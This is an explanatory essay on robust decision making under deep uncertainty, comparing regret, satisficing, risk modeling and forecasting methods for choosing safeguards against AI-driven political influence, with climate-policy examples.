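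Counting successes brings in probabilities more directly. The message safeguard keeps harm within the limit in seven of the eight worlds. Its score of 7/8 equals its expected value if each world has a probability of 1/8, a pass is worth 1, and a failure is worth 0. In 1972, Rosenhead and his colleagues acknowledged this equivalence for their own robustness measure. Mogensen and Thorstad think anyone who counts acceptable futures will find it hard to avoid the charge of smuggling in probabilities "via the back door".

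Analysts can also count probability distributions instead of futures. They list the distributions that the evidence allows and count how many give a policy an acceptable expected result. This method faces an old objection from Leonard Savage, who devised the regret rule. If an analyst thinks the probability of high reach is either 10% or 50%, and gives the two equal weight, the overall probability is 30%, which is the kind of single number that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

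Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that if the evidence is too thin to support any precise number, then none of the listed distributions is the correct one, and the weights need not be probabilities. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. RDM researchers make this position harder to defend when they call the probabilities "unknown", since this suggests that there is a correct probability to know.

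### Mistakes that every model shares

Several models can recommend the same policy because they all contain the same mistake. Most of the climate-economy models used to plan for less than 2°C of warming rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Workman, Darch and colleagues (2021) report in *Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* that the models' heavy use of one removal method, burning plant matter for energy and storing the carbon dioxide, reflects the models' assumptions and structure as much as the method's merits. They are more worried that these results went on to shape how governments framed their emissions targets.

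Models of AI influence could all be wrong in the same way. The three accounts compared earlier differ on how people respond to views far from their own, but all represent an opinion as a position on a line. None can represent people who stop trusting anything they read, including accurate news, so a safeguard could pass under all three while this was happening. Models that take their inputs from paid volunteers would also share any error that comes from studying people who agreed to talk to a chatbot.

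The usual answer is to vary the model's structure as well as its numbers. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy. It lists alternative versions of each part of a climate-economy model, without assuming that anyone knows how likely each is to be right. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each combination of versions, then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the combinations. As the title says, allowing for this uncertainty favours faster cuts in emissions.

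This protects only against mistakes that somebody has thought to list. Lempert and colleagues accept that nobody can identify every relevant factor in advance, which is one reason they encourage participants to add new futures and strategies as the work goes on. A bolder argument is that a policy that does well in all the futures people have imagined will probably also avoid catastrophe in the ones they haven't. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure they would endorse this argument. For influence safeguards, a second model would be more useful if a separate team built it, using different data and its own definition of harm.

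### Rough probabilities or none

People who accept expected-utility theory raise the simpler objection that the developer has to choose something, and that a rough probability at least uses what evidence there is. The philosopher John Broome takes this position on climate change, and Mogensen and Thorstad quote his advice to "do your best with probabilities and values".

A choice can also imply probabilities that the developer has declined to state. If a developer goes by average loss, preferring the reach safeguard to the message safeguard implies that HHH has a probability of more than about 33%, as calculated earlier. If the developer would be embarrassed to defend that figure in public, it should probably reconsider the choice.

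Many RDM researchers recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives an acceptable result across the widest range of futures. In *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011), Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso defend this as a standard of rational choice and warn that trying to maximize utility may be self-deceptive when the probabilities are poorly known. Mogensen and Thorstad identify the underlying worry that the policy that looks best under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude.

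They point out that this worry is a reason to seek robustness but not to satisfice. An analyst could choose the option that is best, rather than merely acceptable, under the largest share of the possible probabilities. Martin Starr proposed this rule in 1966, and RDM researchers cite it as an inspiration.

Mogensen and Thorstad explain why "acceptable" might be a better standard than "best" by treating each set of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, while under robust satisficing, each approves every option that is good enough. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If someone divides the mix into two versions with different subsidies, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax wins with 40%. With approval voting, most voters who accept one version would accept the other, so the mix still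 wins. A message safeguard could also come in many strengths, and whether one is chosen shouldn't depend on how many strengths somebody lists.

This argument requires a fixed standard for what is acceptable. RDM researchers usually define acceptable as having small regret, but an option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. In the eight worlds, removing an option that neither side wanted could change which safeguard had the smallest maximum regret. Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision makers don't want to look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that some outcomes are catastrophic even if nobody could have prevented them. If a campaign swings an election using a model that the developer doesn't control, doing nothing may have zero regret even though the harm is severe.

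The case for a fixed standard holds where a law or a shared judgment sets a limit on harm. Where the parties have no such limit, whoever sets the standard gains a lot of power. Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim to have settled the matter. Approval voting may be better than letting each voter name one favourite, but other voting methods need no standard of acceptability and may be better still. They call this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing for long-term policy.

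### Adding probabilities after the runs

In practice the two sides can get closer than the theory suggests. After finding the conditions that favoured each climate policy, Robalino and Lempert mapped how the choice depended on the probability of high damage from climate change and the probability that the economy departs from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Combining a tax with a subsidy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large.

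The table does the same for the eight worlds, assuming that the three factors are independent, that persistence is equally likely to be low or high, and that the developer wants the lowest expected loss. Each cell gives the probabilities of high reach at which an option is best.

| Effect of a conversation (illustrative) | No safeguard | Message safeguard | Reach safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 2% | Below 35% | Above 35% | Never |
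| Equally likely to be 2% or 10% | Below 4% | Above 4% | Ties at 100% |
| Known to be 10% | Never | Below 56% | Above 56% |

Suppose one analyst puts the chance of high reach at 10% and another puts it at 90%. If both think the effect is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, they will both choose the message safeguard and won't need to settle their disagreement about reach. If a test then shows that the effect is 10%, they will want different safeguards, and better evidence about reach becomes worth collecting.

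A supporter of expected utility could call this ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy modeling, describes sensitivity analysis as the most common way to deal with deep uncertainty. Any competent decision analyst could produce the same table for a problem this small, so the criticism is fair here. RDM has more to offer when a model has thirty uncertain inputs, because the parties need to discuss only the few probabilities that affect the choice.

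### Worst cases and restrictions on speech

A rule based only on the worst case can justify almost any restriction if someone includes a bad enough scenario in the analysis. This is especially troubling when the restriction applies to political speech.

Suppose the developer in the example could also ban political conversations completely, with a loss of 0.40. With high reach at 20%, using the message and reach safeguards together has a worst loss of 0.34, which is lower than the ban's. If somebody raises high reach to 34%, the worst loss with both safeguards becomes 0.403, so the ban becomes the better choice by this measure, even though nobody had to show that a reach of 34% was likely. Users would then lose honest political conversations in all eight worlds because of a danger that appears in one. The 2025 review of climate-economy models similarly criticizes worst-case decisions as often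 too conservative.

Using regret offers some protection because overreaction also counts as a mistake. Even with high reach at 34%, the ban's largest regret is 0.39, about twice the reach safeguard's 0.19. But if the worst case were even more extreme, the ban would also be the best choice under this rule.

Analysts should therefore examine the worst cases for the restriction as well. The software might label ordinary discussion as campaigning, or a government might press the developer to use the restriction against the government's opponents. If analysts include such futures and measure lost honest conversations separately, the parties can set a maximum acceptable loss before they see the results. The parties can also require some evidence for extreme values, such as data on how fast people adopted comparable products. An adaptive plan also helps because it restricts conversations only after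 its trigger condition is met.

### Estimating the risk instead

Some researchers want AI developers to estimate probabilities from the start. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, define risk modeling as two linked tasks. Analysts map the steps that lead from a source of danger to the harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without such estimates can't support real trade-offs.

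For AI influence, the steps might be that someone starts a covert campaign, gets past the developer's account checks, reaches many voters and changes their choices. Analysts would estimate the probability of each step from records where they exist and otherwise from experts, through a structured process that tests the experts' accuracy. They would also have to account for links between the steps. If two steps each have a 10% chance, the chance of both is 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they always happen together. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such links.

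They surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed safety requirements with estimates of probability. For AI, they suggest that regulators could require developers to model their risks, have independent experts check the work, and compare the results with a level of risk that society has decided to tolerate. They also criticise developers for stopping at tests of what a model can do, because they see a capability score as an input to a risk model and not a measure of the risk. A threshold on persuasive effect had the same weakness in the eight worlds.

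A major advantage of explicit estimates is that people can check them. If a developer says that 5% of covert campaigns will escape detection for a month, and auditors later find that 30% did, the developer has to explain the difference. Nobody can score the claim that a future is "plausible". Explicit estimates therefore suit the parts of influence risk that happen often and leave records, such as fake accounts, scams and filter errors.

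They suit the total effect on an election less well, because there are few comparable elections and nobody can directly observe which votes the AI changed. Experts who disagree about whether beliefs spread or fade could still give probabilities, but averaging them would hide the disagreement that matters most. Touzet and colleagues accept that there is little historical data on AI and that descriptive ratings sometimes have to replace numbers.

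Developers could use different approaches for different factors, as the 2026 climate study did. They could use averages for well-measured quantities, such as a model's effect on volunteers, and explore a wide range of values for reach and several theories of how influence spreads.

### Joining scenarios with forecasts

Researchers at RAND and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, have proposed another combination, called integrated strategic forecasting. Participants first write scenarios, then identify the forces behind each one and the signals that would show it was coming. They turn the signals into precise questions and keep those whose answers would be most useful to the decision. A crowd of forecasters gives probabilities, and the project team uses them to update the scenarios. If an answer contradicts an important assumption, the team reconsiders the scenario.

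For AI influence, forecasters might be asked whether the largest developers will together report more than 50 million long political conversations in the month before an election. They could start answering months ahead, which would give a developer an earlier warning than its own usage figures. The method therefore suits the signposts in an adaptive plan, but it is a poor fit for the final harm, because a forecaster can't be scored on how many votes AI changed if nobody ever finds out.

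In 2026, RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* similarly recommended that American intelligence analysts add forecasting to scenario planning. The RAND programme that developed the method with Metaculus has since closed, but RAND keeps the forecasts it collected from several thousand people in a read-only archive.

### Evidence from experiments and practice

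People who use RDM may find it helpful without making better decisions. Lempert and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that the claim that RDM improves decisions would ultimately need empirical testing. Researchers have tested parts of that claim.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the most relevant experiment, in which people recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a lot of uncertainty. Everyone explored a large set of options with a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty to one group as scenarios and to the other as forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

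The result shows that the way analysts present uncertainty can change a decision. That change was an improvement only if the robust strategy was better, which a supporter of expected utility might dispute. The fishery was hypothetical, so there was no real catch to compare the strategies by. If scenarios changed decisions by drawing people's attention to the worst futures, they may also make people readier to accept restrictions on speech that they don't need.

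Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used experiments and interviews with decision makers to evaluate scenario discovery. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, this study and the fishery experiment examine how decision makers use and perceive the tools, and neither follows the long-run results of decisions.

Research on traditional scenario planning is also thin. Phadnis (2017) called the evidence of its effect on managers' thinking "almost nonexistent". An extensive literature search had found only three experiments on managers' judgment, all with students as subjects. Two tested whether scenarios changed the students' confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and the students rated their own decisions as better. A field study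 found that companies using scenario planning grew faster, but this may be because successful companies have more time and money for planning.

Water agencies are among the main users of RDM, and their experience could eventually provide stronger evidence. But it may take decades to learn whether a reservoir plan worked, and an agency sees only the future that actually happens. If a robust plan gets an agency through a drought, a cheaper plan might have done so too. A fair test would compare the long-term results of many agencies that used RDM with those of similar agencies that did not, rather than rely on how satisfied agencies were with a workshop.

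A good analysis may also have no influence on the decision. *Looking back on looking forward*, the European Environment Agency's review of research on scenario planning, lists several reasons. The scenarios may contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people, be poorly connected to the organisation's work or ignore the institutions around it. The review also found a shortage of research on the subject. Another obstacle is that RDM may take more resources than producing new scenarios with existing climate models. Workman and colleagues accept this but argue that the stakes justify it. An AI developer with a few weeks before a release may find that argument harder to accept than a government planning for the next fifty years.

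The method could at least be tested faster on AI influence than on reservoirs. Researchers could give several teams the information that was available before a past model release, then give half of the teams forecasts and the other half an ensemble. They could compare the safeguards each team chose with the use and effects that developers later measured. This test would not capture the votes that AI changed, but it would show which teams had prepared for the reach that occurred.

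### What experts should promise

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that predictions made under deep uncertainty can often undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He wants experts to use several models, keep learning, and work out robust policies with decision makers and the public. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, published later that year, he says that experts should move from asking what will happen to helping find policies with good outcomes "no matter what the future brings".

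No set of simulations can fully support that last phrase. An expert whose safeguard passed every run can tell legislators which assumptions the safeguard relies on and at what level of reach it would fail. The expert can also ask them how many honest conversations they are willing to lose, a question that modeling can't settle. Some legislators will think the expert is avoiding the question of whether AI will swing the next election. Lempert believes this way of working can repair the relationship between experts and the public, but the fishery experiment offers little support for that belief because it compared people's choices of strategy.
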